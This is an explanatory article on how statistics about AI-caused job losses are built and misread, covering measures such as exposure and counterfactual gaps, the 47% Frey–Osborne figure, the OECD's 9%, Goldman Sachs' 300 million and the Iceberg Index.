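# How reliable are viral statistics about AI-driven job losses?

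## What a job-loss statistic can measure

Since the 2010s, economists, consultancies, company executives and government agencies have tried to quantify the jobs that artificial intelligence (AI) removes or may one day remove. The best-known figures include 47% of US jobs at risk, 300 million jobs worldwide, nearly 100 million in the United States, 92 million displaced by 2030, half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and a monthly tally of layoffs that employers blame on AI. These figures refer to different things, although journalists and politicians tend to quote them as rival estimates of one quantity. Some are estimates of what software could do, some are a chief executive's expectations, and only a few come from counting people who had a job and then did not.

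Headlines use "jobs lost to AI" to mean at least six things: jobs whose tasks AI could affect, jobs AI is forecast to displace, cuts an employer says it intends to make, cuts it has announced, a fall in employment relative to a comparison group, and the gap between actual employment and an estimate of what it would have been without AI.

### One firm, six numbers

An insurance company starts January with 100 employees, 40 of whom process claims. During the year, it buys an AI system that reads claims and drafts decisions, and its business grows by 10%. The company lays off one claims processor because of the system. Three more quit for their own reasons, and the manager doesn't replace them because the department now needs fewer people. Other departments hire six people. In December the company has 102 employees, 36 in claims and 66 elsewhere.

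| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 40 jobs in 100 | A researcher judges that AI could do half the work of a claims processor |
| Forecast of displacement | 15 jobs in five years | A consultant guesses how many of the 40 jobs will go |
| Stated intention | 10 jobs in three years | The chief executive answers a survey in January |
| Announced cut | 6 jobs | A press release in May names AI as the reason |
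| Relative decline | 18% | An economist compares claims staff with everyone else |
| Gap from a counterfactual | 8 jobs | The same economist estimates the December headcount without AI |

A journalist could defend any of these in print, yet the company laid off one person and ended the year with two more employees than it started with. That gain of two is its *net job change*, the number of jobs created minus the number lost over a period.

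*Exposure* is the share of a job's tasks, hours or wages that AI could technically perform or speed up. Job losses can't be inferred from exposure alone, and the figure depends heavily on how the researcher adds it up. For example, a company might have 100 full-time employees, 40 of them claims processors. If AI could do half of each claims processor's hours and a tenth of everyone else's, then 40% of employees hold jobs that are at least half exposed, 26% of all hours are exposed, and 100% of employees have some exposure. The exposed hours also equal 26 *full-time equivalents*, a unit calculated by dividing total hours of work by the hours of one full-time worker. Those hours are spread across all 100 employees, so the figure does not correspond to 26 particular people.

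AI exposure scores are based on rougher data than they appear to be. Many US researchers start from O*NET, a government database of tasks and skills for more than 900 occupations. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, notes that each occupation's profile draws on an average of only 71 observations, some from as far back as 2006. Exposure also explains some, but far from all, of the variation in AI adoption across occupations and tasks, according to a nationally representative survey of US workers by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* In most occupations where generative AI is used, fewer than half of the workers use it. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics released its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), it cautioned against treating them as forecasts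 of worker replacement. The trade site TechInformed reported that the categories do not distinguish between AI automating a task and AI helping a worker do it.

*Displacement* means a worker losing a job, or a job ceasing to exist, because a technology does the work. The two counts can differ, as at the insurance company, where AI displaced four jobs but only one worker. A displacement forecast combines exposure with assumptions about cost, speed of adoption, and whether cheaper claims handling brings in more customers. Different assumptions would change the figure of 15 jobs to 3 or 30.

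Official projections also depend on assumptions, and these tend to produce reassuring results. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the agency's ten-year figures describe what would happen under stated assumptions and are not forecasts. The agency assumes that technology will progress roughly as it has in the past, and it adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence. A projection of steady employment growth is therefore weak evidence that AI will be harmless, because the agency assumed much of that result.

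The chief executive's figure of ten jobs reflects an intention. She may mean it, but she loses nothing if she is wrong, and her estimate may be based more on a sales demonstration than on her claims department's work. An *announced job cut*, a reduction that an employer says it plans, commits her a little further. It is an *AI-attributed cut* when the employer gives AI as a reason. Of the six cuts in the May press release, one was a layoff and three came from leaving vacant jobs unfilled. The company dropped the other two without announcing it when claims increased, so a tally of announcements would still include all six.

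The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) adds several objections that would hold even if every announced cut took place. Companies have incentives both to overstate and to understate AI's role. Announcements also leave out changes in hiring and new firms that AI makes possible. If the insurance company's lower costs drive a rival out of business, the rival's staff lose their jobs because of AI even if they never worked with it, and it's possible that neither company's press release would mention AI. So an announcement count can be too high or too low, and its critics are too quick to treat it simply as an exaggeration.

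A *relative decline* is how much one group's employment fell compared with another group's. Claims staff went from 40 to 36, or 90% of the starting number, while everyone else went from 60 to 66, or 110%. Dividing 0.90 by 1.10 gives 0.82, a relative decline of 18%, although the claims department itself shrank by 10%. A relative decline can appear without anyone leaving. If claims had grown from 40 to 42 while the rest grew from 60 to 66, the economist would still report a relative decline of between 4% and 5%. A headline can easily shorten "employment fell 18% relative to other workers" to "employment fell 18%", which is a different claim.

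A *counterfactual* is an estimate of what would have happened without AI, and economists measure AI's effect against it. If both parts of the company had grown with the business, it would have had 44 claims processors and 66 other staff, or 110 in total. It has 102, so the gap is eight jobs. The eight missing processors are 18% of 44, which matches the relative decline, but only on the assumption that claims staff would have grown at the same rate as the other departments. If the company had already planned to send some claims work to a contractor and would have ended the year with 40 processors anyway, the gap would be four. If instead the AI system brought in enough new business to pay for three of the six new hires, the company would have had 107 staff without AI, and the gap would be five.

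Real comparisons have the same problem. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, points out that occupations with high AI exposure are often also ones where people can work from home. If employers hire fewer juniors because of remote work, a comparison of exposed with unexposed occupations will count that change as an effect of AI. Of the six measures, a counterfactual comes closest to what the public wants to know, but it is the only one nobody can observe.

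Careful writers mix the categories too. EconoFact's *Has AI already caused some job displacement?* (2025), a brief from a network of academic economists, cites a relative decline among young workers and a nine-month total of announced cuts. It then compares the displacement with the number of departures from US jobs in a single month and calls it a small fraction of labour market churn. That conclusion may well be right, but the fraction has little meaning because the departures include everyone who quit or retired and cover a different length of time.

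### What the instruments record

The US *household survey*, formally the Current Population Survey, produces the unemployment rate. Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month and count people. A person is unemployed if she had no job in the survey week and actively looked for one in the previous month. People who have given up looking are left out, so the claims processor would count as unemployed only while she was searching. The survey covers the self-employed and records occupation and age, but its sample size limits its precision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* reports that total employment has to move by about 600,000 in a month for the change to be statistically significant at the 90% level. Goldschlag considers the sample unsuitable for a narrow group, such as programmers aged 22 to 25.

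The closest thing to an official measure of displacement comes from questions about lost jobs that interviewers add to their survey every second January. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts people as displaced if their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. AI is not among the possible answers. Someone replaced by software would presumably choose "position or shift abolished", as would someone whose department merged with another. The agency's headline count includes only people who had held the job for at least three years. For 2023 to 2025, that excludes 4.1 million of 7.4 million displaced workers, including nearly all the young ones.

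The monthly jobs figure comes from a separate *payroll survey*, which samples about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note*. It counts jobs, so a person with two jobs counts twice, and it omits the self-employed. The larger sample makes it much more precise, and a monthly change of about 136,000 is statistically significant. Once a year the Bureau corrects the level against unemployment insurance tax records, which nearly all employers must file. But the survey has no data on occupation. The insurance company would report 102 jobs, up two, and the shift out of claims would not appear. If AI removed 100,000 jobs in one month, statisticians could not separate the loss from noise in either survey. A year of such losses would probably show, but nothing in the data would connect them with AI.

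The *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* tracks hires and departures at a sample of about 21,000 workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* divides *separations*, meaning all departures from jobs in a month, into quits, layoffs and discharges, and a remainder that includes retirements and deaths. Hires minus separations give the net job change. Over the year, the insurance company would report six hires, three quits and one layoff, for a net gain of two jobs. *Layoffs and discharges* are departures initiated by the employer. The Bureau's *Data Definitions* includes in this category departures due to eliminated positions, mergers, plant closures, the end of seasonal work, and firings for misconduct. The results are broken down by industry and region but not by occupation, and the questionnaire does not mention AI. Goldschlag wants the agency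 to add questions about AI, and a bipartisan group of US senators has made a similar request.

Two administrative records are faster but less complete. States count claims for unemployment insurance every week, but Beech notes that in some years most unemployed people did not apply. Large employers must file *WARN notices*, advance warnings of mass layoffs under federal or state law. One dismissal at a company of 100 would not require a notice, and the notices leave out remote workers and contractors.

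*Private payroll records* allow the closest look at particular groups. ADP, a company that runs payroll for other businesses, has enough of them that researchers can follow workers of one age in one occupation month by month. But ADP's clients are not a representative sample of employers, and its records don't show whether an employer uses AI. Researchers therefore give each occupation a score for its exposure to AI and compare groups. The result is a relative decline, which depends on all the assumptions above.

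*Firm surveys* ask employers directly. The largest of the frequent ones is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to panels of about 200,000 firms, of which 10% to 15% respond. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) notes that the Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Firms can answer only that it increased, decreased or did not change, so a company that cut one job gives the same answer as one that cut a thousand. The insurance manager would have to choose between "decreased", because of the claims desk, and "increased", because the firm grew. To answer correctly, she would have to estimate what the firm's employment would have been without AI, and Goldschlag expects this to get harder the longer a firm has used AI.

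Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods and services and began asking whether they used it in any business function, and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from 10% to 17%. Surveys of executives often ask about both the past three years and the next three, and only the answers about the past describe something that has happened. The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England and partners ran one such survey with about 6,000 senior managers in four countries.

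Most of these instruments track freelancers poorly. The payroll survey excludes them, and the household survey still counts a translator who has lost half her clients as employed. *Records of freelance platforms* such as Upwork and Fiverr fill part of the gap with data on job posts, prices and completed contracts, often by the day. They cover only work that passes through the platform, so researchers cannot tell whether a translator who disappears from the records has taken a salaried job or cannot find work. Some studies instead use companies' expense records to see whether spending on freelancers falls as spending on AI rises.

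No instrument on this list records why a job disappeared, apart from what an employer or worker chooses to report. The Census Bureau comes closest to having the necessary data, since it surveys firms about whether they use AI and holds records that link workers to their employers over time. But Beech reports that the agency has not joined the two, and the worker records don't include occupations anyway.

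Jobs that employers never open are even harder to measure because, as Lorica (2026) observes in *AI and the Job Market*, they produce no layoff announcements or unemployment claims. Online job postings can show a fall in hiring, but one 2024 analysis that Beech cites found that employers never meant to fill about a fifth of the listings. The official turnover survey counts a vacancy as an opening only if the employer is actively recruiting for it. The three empty desks at the insurance company therefore appear in the data as three quits, which look like any others, and no openings.

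## "47% of US jobs are at risk"

The oldest of these figures comes from *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 working paper by two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne. It estimated that about 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation with computer-controlled equipment. An academic journal published the study in 2017, and it had more than 4,100 citations by August 2019, according to *Behind the headline number* (2019) by the Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland. Much of what follows draws on their paper, which examines the study's method stage by stage.

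### From 70 judgements to a percentage

In early 2013 Frey and Osborne gathered a group of machine-learning researchers at an Oxford workshop. They picked 70 occupations they felt confident labelling, read the job descriptions in the O*NET database, and gave each one a 1 or a 0. A 1 meant that, given enough data, state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in the job. The 37 occupations that got a 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers, loan officers and accountants, and the 33 that got a 0 included surgeons, lawyers, clergy and plumbers.

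Next they needed to score the occupations nobody had labelled. They argued that three kinds of work would remain hard to automate for a decade or two: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that relies on social skills, such as negotiating or caring for people. They chose nine of the 246 job characteristics in O*NET to represent these kinds of work, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They then described each occupation with nine numbers, one for each characteristic.

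A statistical classifier then learned how the nine numbers relate to the labels. It gives every occupation a hidden score *f*, on the assumption that occupations with similar numbers have similar scores, and converts the score to a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a score above about 0.85 gives a probability above 0.7. An occupation that resembles none of the 70 gets a probability close to 0.5, because the classifier has no similar examples to use.

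Frey and Osborne applied the classifier to all 702 occupations for which they had data, including the 70 the experts had labelled, so its estimates could differ from the experts' labels. The experts had given waiters a 0, but the classifier gave them a probability of 0.94, so they count towards the 47%. Surveyors went from a 1 to a probability of 0.38. Frey and Osborne considered this a strength because the overall pattern could correct mistaken labels.

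Finally, they counted every job in an occupation scoring above 0.7 as high risk, every job in one scoring below 0.3 as low risk, and the rest as medium risk. The shares were 47% high, 33% low and 19% medium.

This measures exposure, but it treats each occupation as either fully automatable or not. Accountants' score of 0.94 means Frey and Osborne thought it 94% likely that computers could do everything an accountant does. It doesn't mean that 94% of accountants will lose their jobs, or that computers can do 94% of their work.

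Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this 100 times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the first as more automatable about nine times in ten. This is good evidence that the experts labelled consistently but no evidence that they labelled correctly, because a classifier trained on a consistent mistake will reproduce it.

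Coelli and Borland think the group made such mistakes. They find it hard to see how it agreed on a 1 for accountants. The official description of the job includes interpreting records to give advice, and the task list includes interviewing workers and conferring with company officials. They also object to the phrase "given enough data". Gathering information was of at least average importance in 12 of the 13 analytical and professional occupations that got a 1, but the wording of the question meant the experts had to assume that this part of the job was already done.

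The results don't fit Frey and Osborne's own theory very well either. The theory treats manual dexterity as an obstacle to automation, so jobs that need it should be safer. But the average dexterity rating was 36 in the high-risk group and 22 in the low-risk group. Coelli and Borland found no relation between dexterity and the original 70 labels, and they suspect the labelling caused the mismatch.

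### What the cut-off does

Frey and Osborne gave no reason for setting the cut-off at 0.7. Coelli and Borland recalculated the total with other cut-offs and with a simpler classifier trained on the same 70 labels. They counted employees but not the self-employed, so their version of the 47% figure is 48%.

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Share of US jobs, Frey and Osborne's scores | Share of US jobs, simpler classifier |
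|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% |

Frey and Osborne could have reported 64% or 31% from the same judgments about the technology by choosing a different cutoff for high risk. Their cutoff of 0.7 also separates occupations with similar scores. The 47% includes all personal care aides, who scored 0.74, but no maids and housekeeping cleaners, who scored 0.69 and hold about 1% of US jobs.

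### "A decade or two"

Frey and Osborne called the high-risk jobs "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two" and wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and they did not estimate how many new jobs automation might create.

Frey and Osborne were less careful elsewhere. They suggested reading the probability scale as a rough timeline, on which high-scoring occupations would be automated "relatively soon". Because the scores bunch near 0 and 1, they described two waves of automation with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland argue that the bunching is probably an artefact of the classifier and of an almost even split between 1s and 0s. In any case, the probability that a machine can do a job does not indicate when it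 will. Frey defended the figure to the New Statesman in 2020, calling it "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

Readers understandably took the figure for a forecast of job losses. Even a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics retrospective describes it as a forecast that total jobs would fall by 47% in 20 years.

### Why another team got 9%

By 2016, other researchers had applied the American scores to their own countries' occupations and got 35% for Finland and 59% for Germany. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, commissioned *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), in which Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn argued that machines take over tasks but rarely whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different work. Using the same 70% cut-off, they estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk.

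They didn't ask a new panel of experts. They started from Frey and Osborne's scores and reworked them in four steps.

1. They took an international survey in which workers report what they do at work, and matched the US respondents to the 2013 scores. The survey data gave occupations only in broad groups, so each worker received several candidate scores, one for each detailed occupation that might be hers.
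2. They estimated how the scores vary with workers' tasks, and also with their education, skills, pay, industry and size of firm.
3. For each worker, they gave more weight to the candidate scores that best fitted this pattern. Then they estimated the pattern again, and repeated the process until the weights settled.
4. They gave each worker the single score that the pattern predicts for someone with her tasks and background, and counted the workers at 70% or above.

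Arntz and colleagues say the estimate drops from 47% to 9% because work varies within occupations. Bookkeeping clerks scored 98% for automation risk in 2013, but only 24% of them do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, who scored 92%, the share is 4%. Group work and face-to-face contact are hard to automate, so most of these workers get a lower score than they would from their job title alone.

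But some of the drop comes from applying a fixed cut-off to less extreme scores. Suppose half of all workers score 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so half are at high risk. A statistical model that can only partly tell the two groups apart might predict 0.65 for the first and 0.35 for the second. The average score is still 0.5, but nobody is above the 0.7 cut-off, so the share at high risk is zero. Arntz and colleagues' scores did move away from the extremes in this way, and even a modest shift can remove many jobs from the count.

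If jobs within an occupation such as bookkeeping really differ enough to explain the drop from 47% to 9%, the lower figure is a correction. Coelli and Borland, who are also critical of the 47%, doubt that they do. They think the main cause is that the survey sorts workers into only 39 broad groups and asks about a limited set of tasks, which blurs real differences between occupations. Frey made a related complaint to the New Statesman, saying that the OECD had not published a single plot to show that variation within occupations explains the gap. Arntz and colleagues do report figures for bookkeepers and salespeople, but two occupations are not enough to show how much of the 38-point difference comes from such variation. A later OECD estimate, reported by Hyee, put the US figure at 10% and the average across countries at 14%.

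The lower figure can also be too reassuring. An employer can cut staff without automating 70% of any job. None of the 40 claims processors in the insurance example would count as high risk, yet four of their jobs disappeared. Arntz and colleagues warn against equating their own figure with expected losses, but they only give reasons to expect fewer losses: firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and automation creates demand for new work.

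### What happened to the high-risk jobs

The working paper's "decade or two" reached ten years in September 2023 and will reach twenty in 2033. Strictly speaking, employment data can't refute the 47%, because Frey and Osborne made no claim about how many jobs would be lost. But the data can be used to test whether the occupations they scored as higher-risk later struggled more.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics retrospective covers 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples. The table lists some of the retrospective's job counts beside the 2013 scores. Total US employment grew by 6.6% over the same ten years.

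| Occupation | 2013 score | Jobs in 2008 | Jobs in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 341,600 | 167,700 | −50.9% |
| Tax preparers | 0.99 | 95,800 | 86,600 | −9.7% |
| Loan officers | 0.98 | 327,800 | 316,200 | −3.5% |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | 3,550,000 | 3,648,500 | +2.8% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 0.94 | 301,500 | 342,900 | +13.7% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | 1,798,400 | 1,958,800 | +8.9% |
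| Computer programmers | 0.48 | 426,700 | 250,300 | −41.3% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 50,900 | 76,100 | +49.4% |

Telemarketing's decline fits its risk score, but the occupation had already shrunk by 37% in the decade before 2009, long before the advances Frey and Osborne had in mind. Programmers, who scored in the middle of the risk scale, lost 41% of their jobs. Truck driving, which Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over soon, grew faster than overall employment. The retrospective has no figures for accountants, but tax preparers, the nearest occupation it covers, lost about 9,000 jobs.

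Coelli and Borland ran a broader test on 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. Jobs in high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4% and jobs in all the others by 10.9%, a gap that could be due to chance. When they used the full range of scores instead of the cut-off, higher-scoring occupations did grow significantly more slowly. Most of this link disappeared once they accounted for whether an occupation consists of routine work, a distinction economists had used since 2003. So the scores were of some use in showing which jobs would lag, but they added little to what economists could already have said. Personal care aides, in the high-risk group, nearly doubled in number from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

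International results are similar. Hyee summarises work by Georgieff and Milanez, who used the OECD's measure of risk to follow 38 occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment rose in every country, and no more slowly in those with more jobs at risk. Within countries, however, high-risk jobs grew by 6% and low-risk jobs by 18%. High-risk jobs might have grown faster without automation.

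Some of the figure's critics have been careless too. *Oops* (2022), an article from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, wrongly says Frey and Osborne predicted that technology would probably eliminate 47% of jobs within 20 years. It then declares the prediction wrong after nine years because the job losses hadn't happened.

Nearly all of this evidence stops in 2018 or 2019, before generative AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that between 2024 and 2034 employment will fall by 3.9% in office and administrative support, 2.0% in sales and 1.1% in production, all areas where Frey and Osborne found many high-risk jobs. These declines are small, but the projections rest on the agency's cautious assumptions about technology.

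### A 2013 number in the age of chatbots

Frey and Osborne were working soon after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and they thought of automation mainly as robots, self-driving vehicles and software that finds patterns in large datasets. Chat programs kept failing to pass for human in an annual contest, which they took as a sign that work requiring social skills is hard to automate. They put the risk of automation at 5.5% for editors and 8% for graphic designers, and found that risk fell as pay and education rose.

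Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne concluded that generative AI had widened the scope of automation but would also make many jobs easier for people with lower skills. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, they now thought remote jobs were more likely to disappear and in-person communication was more valuable. They expected firms to have a person check the output, because the systems produce false information, and to avoid using them where mistakes have serious consequences. Creative professionals might face more competition and lower wages, a worse outlook than the 5.5% or 8% figures suggest.

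Frey and Osborne still expected automation to cause job losses, but they did not blame the new generative AI systems. In October 2023 they published an article titled *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". These opinions were about the models of 2023, which are now several generations old, and they need the same caution as the scores from 2013.

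People still cite the 47% figure despite the reappraisal. In 2026, Wikipedia's *Carl Benedikt Frey* introduces it as an early and much-cited finding about AI's effect on labour markets. That is fair as history, since the study did concern machine learning. But a reader who knows AI mainly through chatbots is likely to take it as an estimate of what chatbots can do, and nobody involved in the study had seen a chatbot that worked well.

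Other projects have also used the scores for individual occupations. In 2015 Frey and Osborne helped the BBC build "Will a robot take your job?", a web tool that, according to a case study for the REF, the UK's official assessment of university research, applied their estimates to British occupations. Lightcast, a labour-market data company, combined their findings with O*NET data to make an automation index, which Butler Community College's *Jobs Automation Risk Index* uses to rate jobs in ten Kansas counties. Someone who looks up an occupation there sees a local number that looks current and has little reason to suspect that it is partly based on a 2013 workshop.

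The 47% figure comes from a 2013 study that used a classifier trained on expert opinions about 70 occupations. It is the share of US jobs in occupations where the classifier put the chance that computers could eventually take over completely above 70%. It does not measure how many of those jobs would disappear, or when, and it was not an estimate of what generative AI can do.

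## "300 million jobs" and "11.7% of the workforce"

Frey and Osborne treated each occupation as something computers could take over completely or not at all. Most researchers since then have estimated what part of each job AI could do and added up the parts. They often express the total in jobs or workers, which makes it sound like a count of people. Two of these totals became famous. In March 2023, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI could do work equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs worldwide. In autumn 2025, researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, published a figure of 11.7%, which headlines reported as the share of the US workforce that AI could already replace.

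### How Goldman Sachs reached 300 million

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published the estimate in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, a note for the bank's clients. The note is mostly about growth, and its job figures feed into a calculation that AI could eventually raise annual world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion.

The economists started from O*NET, which rates how important work activities are in each job and scores their difficulty on a seven-point scale. Based on earlier research into possible uses of generative AI, they classed 13 of 39 activities as exposed, including processing information, scheduling and documenting. They assumed that AI could do these activities up to a difficulty of 4. For checking compliance with rules, a 1 means reviewing forms for completeness, a 4 evaluating a complicated insurance claim, and a 6 ruling on a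 complicated motion in court.

They then calculated each occupation's exposure as the share of its essential tasks that AI could automate, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. They assumed AI could not automate occupations with a lot of physical or outdoor work.

Suppose a claims processor's job consists of four activities. Recording information and checking claims against the policy each carry 30% of the weight, while negotiating with claimants and training new staff each carry 20%. Only the first two are on the list of 13. If both have a difficulty of 4 or less, the job is 60% exposed. If O*NET rated claim-checking at 4.5, a strict reading of the rule would cut the exposure to 30%, even though the job and the software were the same.

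About two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure, and in most of those AI could do between a quarter and a half of the work. Weighted by the number of people in each occupation, the share of US work that AI could do was 25%. It was 46% in office and administrative support, 44% in legal work and 6% in construction. A similar estimate for the euro area was 24%.

To get a world figure, Hatzius and colleagues adjusted for each country's mix of industries and assumed AI would not affect farming in emerging economies. This gave 18% of all work, which they converted into 300 million full-time equivalents. They don't show the conversion, and it is hard to reproduce. 300 million is 18% of about 1.7 billion full-time jobs, but more than 3 billion people worldwide have work. They may have included only some countries, or counted part-time and informal work as fewer full-time jobs.

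### Weak points in the score

The list of 13 activities reflects what a few economists in early 2023 thought generative AI would be good at, and nobody tested an AI system on these tasks. The difficulty scale describes how hard a task is for people, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for software. In the monitoring category, checking whether bread has finished baking is a 2 and testing electrical circuits is a 4, so the rule counts both as tasks generative AI could do. Excluding physical occupations only partly solves this, because it leaves in the hands-on tasks of every other job.

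The weights are also a problem because they reflect how important a task is, not how much time workers spend on it. Handling an engine failure is among a pilot's most important tasks, but most pilots spend almost no working hours on it. Yet Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) describes the 25% as a share of all work hours. The ratings can't support that description unless the bank's economists have redone the calculation with time-use data.

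The global figure also assumes that a clerk in Lagos does roughly the same work as a clerk in Ohio. Goldman's economists adjusted for industry, and Goldman Sachs has since estimated 10% to 20% for emerging economies and about 25% for advanced ones. But an office that keeps paper files can't use a chatbot to process them, whatever the occupation's score.

Assuming a more capable AI hardly changes the estimate. When Hatzius and colleagues repeated the US calculation, much weaker AI cut exposure from 25% to 14%, but much stronger AI raised it only to 27%. Adding robots that can do physical work raised it to 35%. The list of 13 activities and the exclusion of physical jobs limit the score, and the 2023 baseline was already close to the maximum. This may be why the bank was still quoting 25% in 2026, although AI had improved enormously.

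The score, like the Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories, doesn't distinguish between AI replacing a worker and AI helping her. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) compares customer service representatives with interior designers. Both jobs are exposed, but a designer has to visit sites and do less predictable work, so AI is more likely to help her than to replace her.

### Ten people and 2.5 jobs

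An office of ten people, each with a quarter of their work exposed, would add 2.5 full-time-equivalent "jobs" to the total, even though AI can't do anyone's whole job. The manager could keep all ten people and use the freed time to clear a backlog or take on more customers. She could also leave the next two vacancies unfilled and have eight people do the remaining 7.5 jobs' worth of work. Or she might find that checking the software's output takes up half the time it saves, so only 1.25 full-time equivalents are free.

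Another office of ten could add the same 2.5 to the 300 million with two fully exposed jobs, one half-exposed job and seven jobs with no exposure. Two or three people there have good reason to worry.

Goldman originally wrote that AI "could expose the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs to automation". Nine days later, Banks (2023) tweeted that Goldman had predicted 300 million jobs "will be lost". Goldman itself later dropped the word "equivalent", referring in a March 2026 article to 300 million jobs exposed to automation. That suggests 300 million particular jobs, when the exposed work is spread over far more.

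### From 7% displaced to 9%

The 2023 note also contained a much smaller estimate of how many jobs AI would replace. Hatzius and colleagues assumed "for illustration" that AI would probably replace workers whose jobs were at least 50% exposed, help those whose jobs were 10% to 49% exposed, and not affect the rest. Under those assumptions, AI would replace 7% of US workers and help 63%. It would help all ten people in the first office.

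They gave no evidence for the 50% line but used the result in their main growth estimate, which assumes that AI fully displaces about 7% of workers and that most of them then find jobs that are only slightly less productive. They considered the findings too uncertain to include in the bank's economic forecasts.

The 7% is also the fairer number to compare with Frey and Osborne's 47%, since both count whole jobs, though by different tests. Hatzius and colleagues' 25% adds up parts of jobs, but their chart puts it next to the 47% as if both measured full-time equivalent employment exposed to automation.

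Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (August 2025) gives a new displacement estimate of 6% to 7% of US workers, with a range of 3% to 14% under other assumptions. It also estimates that 2.5% of US employment would be at risk if the ways companies were then using AI spread to the whole economy and employers cut jobs in proportion to the time saved.

For the new estimate, Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong expected AI to raise labour productivity by 15%, according to Fortune (2026). They used the past relationship between productivity gains from technology and job losses, rather than a cut-off, to work out how many workers that would displace.

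By June 2026 the economists had raised the estimate to just over 9%, or about 15 million workers over ten years. The expected productivity gain hadn't changed, but they now measured how many people lost or left their jobs instead of how much unemployment rose after new technology arrived. The unemployment measure misses people who quickly find another job or stop looking for one. In the past, each 1% rise in productivity from new technology increased the share of jobs lost by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points and reduced hiring by about 0.2 points, according to Zhao Ying (赵颖), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. For a 15% productivity gain, the upper job-loss figure gives 9%, and the hiring figure gives 3%, the further drag on employment that Briggs attributes to slower hiring.

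The 9% depends on a productivity forecast and on the assumption that AI will displace workers at the same rate as earlier technologies. If AI raised productivity by 30%, the same method would give 18%.

Most of these 15 million people would move to other jobs. In June, Briggs described them as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions", but by October he was calling them displaced (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Briggs expected unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point at its peak, provided the losses were spread over ten years and most people found work within a year. Its headline changes "could be displaced" to "will eliminate".

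The bank's reassurance also makes the problem look smaller than it is. Briggs points out that the US economy creates 25 to 35 million jobs a year, and 1.5 million displaced workers a year would equal only about 5% of that. But most new jobs replace others that disappeared in the same year.

Some workers can also fare much worse than the average. Zhao reports that employment fell by an average of 25% over five years in 25 occupations that earlier technology hit hard, including travel agents, typists and bank tellers. Photo processors lost nearly 60% of their jobs. Goldman's economists chose these occupations because technology had affected them so badly, so the figures show roughly how large losses can be in the worst-affected jobs.

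### The Iceberg Index

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) is meant to give US state governments a way to measure AI exposure without waiting for layoffs. Its co-authors include a North Carolina legislator and staff from Utah's AI policy office. The paper describes 151 million workers by occupation, skills and location, covering 923 occupations and about 3,000 counties. Its list of skills, drawn largely from O*NET, has more than 32,000 entries.

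They then collected more than 13,000 AI tools from Zapier, a service that automates tasks across different apps; OpenTools, an online directory; and software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets language models operate other programs. They counted a skill as automatable if a language model could use one of these tools to do tasks that need it. They scored each occupation from 0 to 100%, giving more weight to its more important skills, then combined the scores with each occupation's number of workers and wages to get a total.

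The 11.7% figure doesn't depend on how simulated workers behave, although the study is known for simulating 151 million of them on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Chopra and colleagues describe the figure as a baseline with no assumptions about adoption, and they leave the simulation results for future work.

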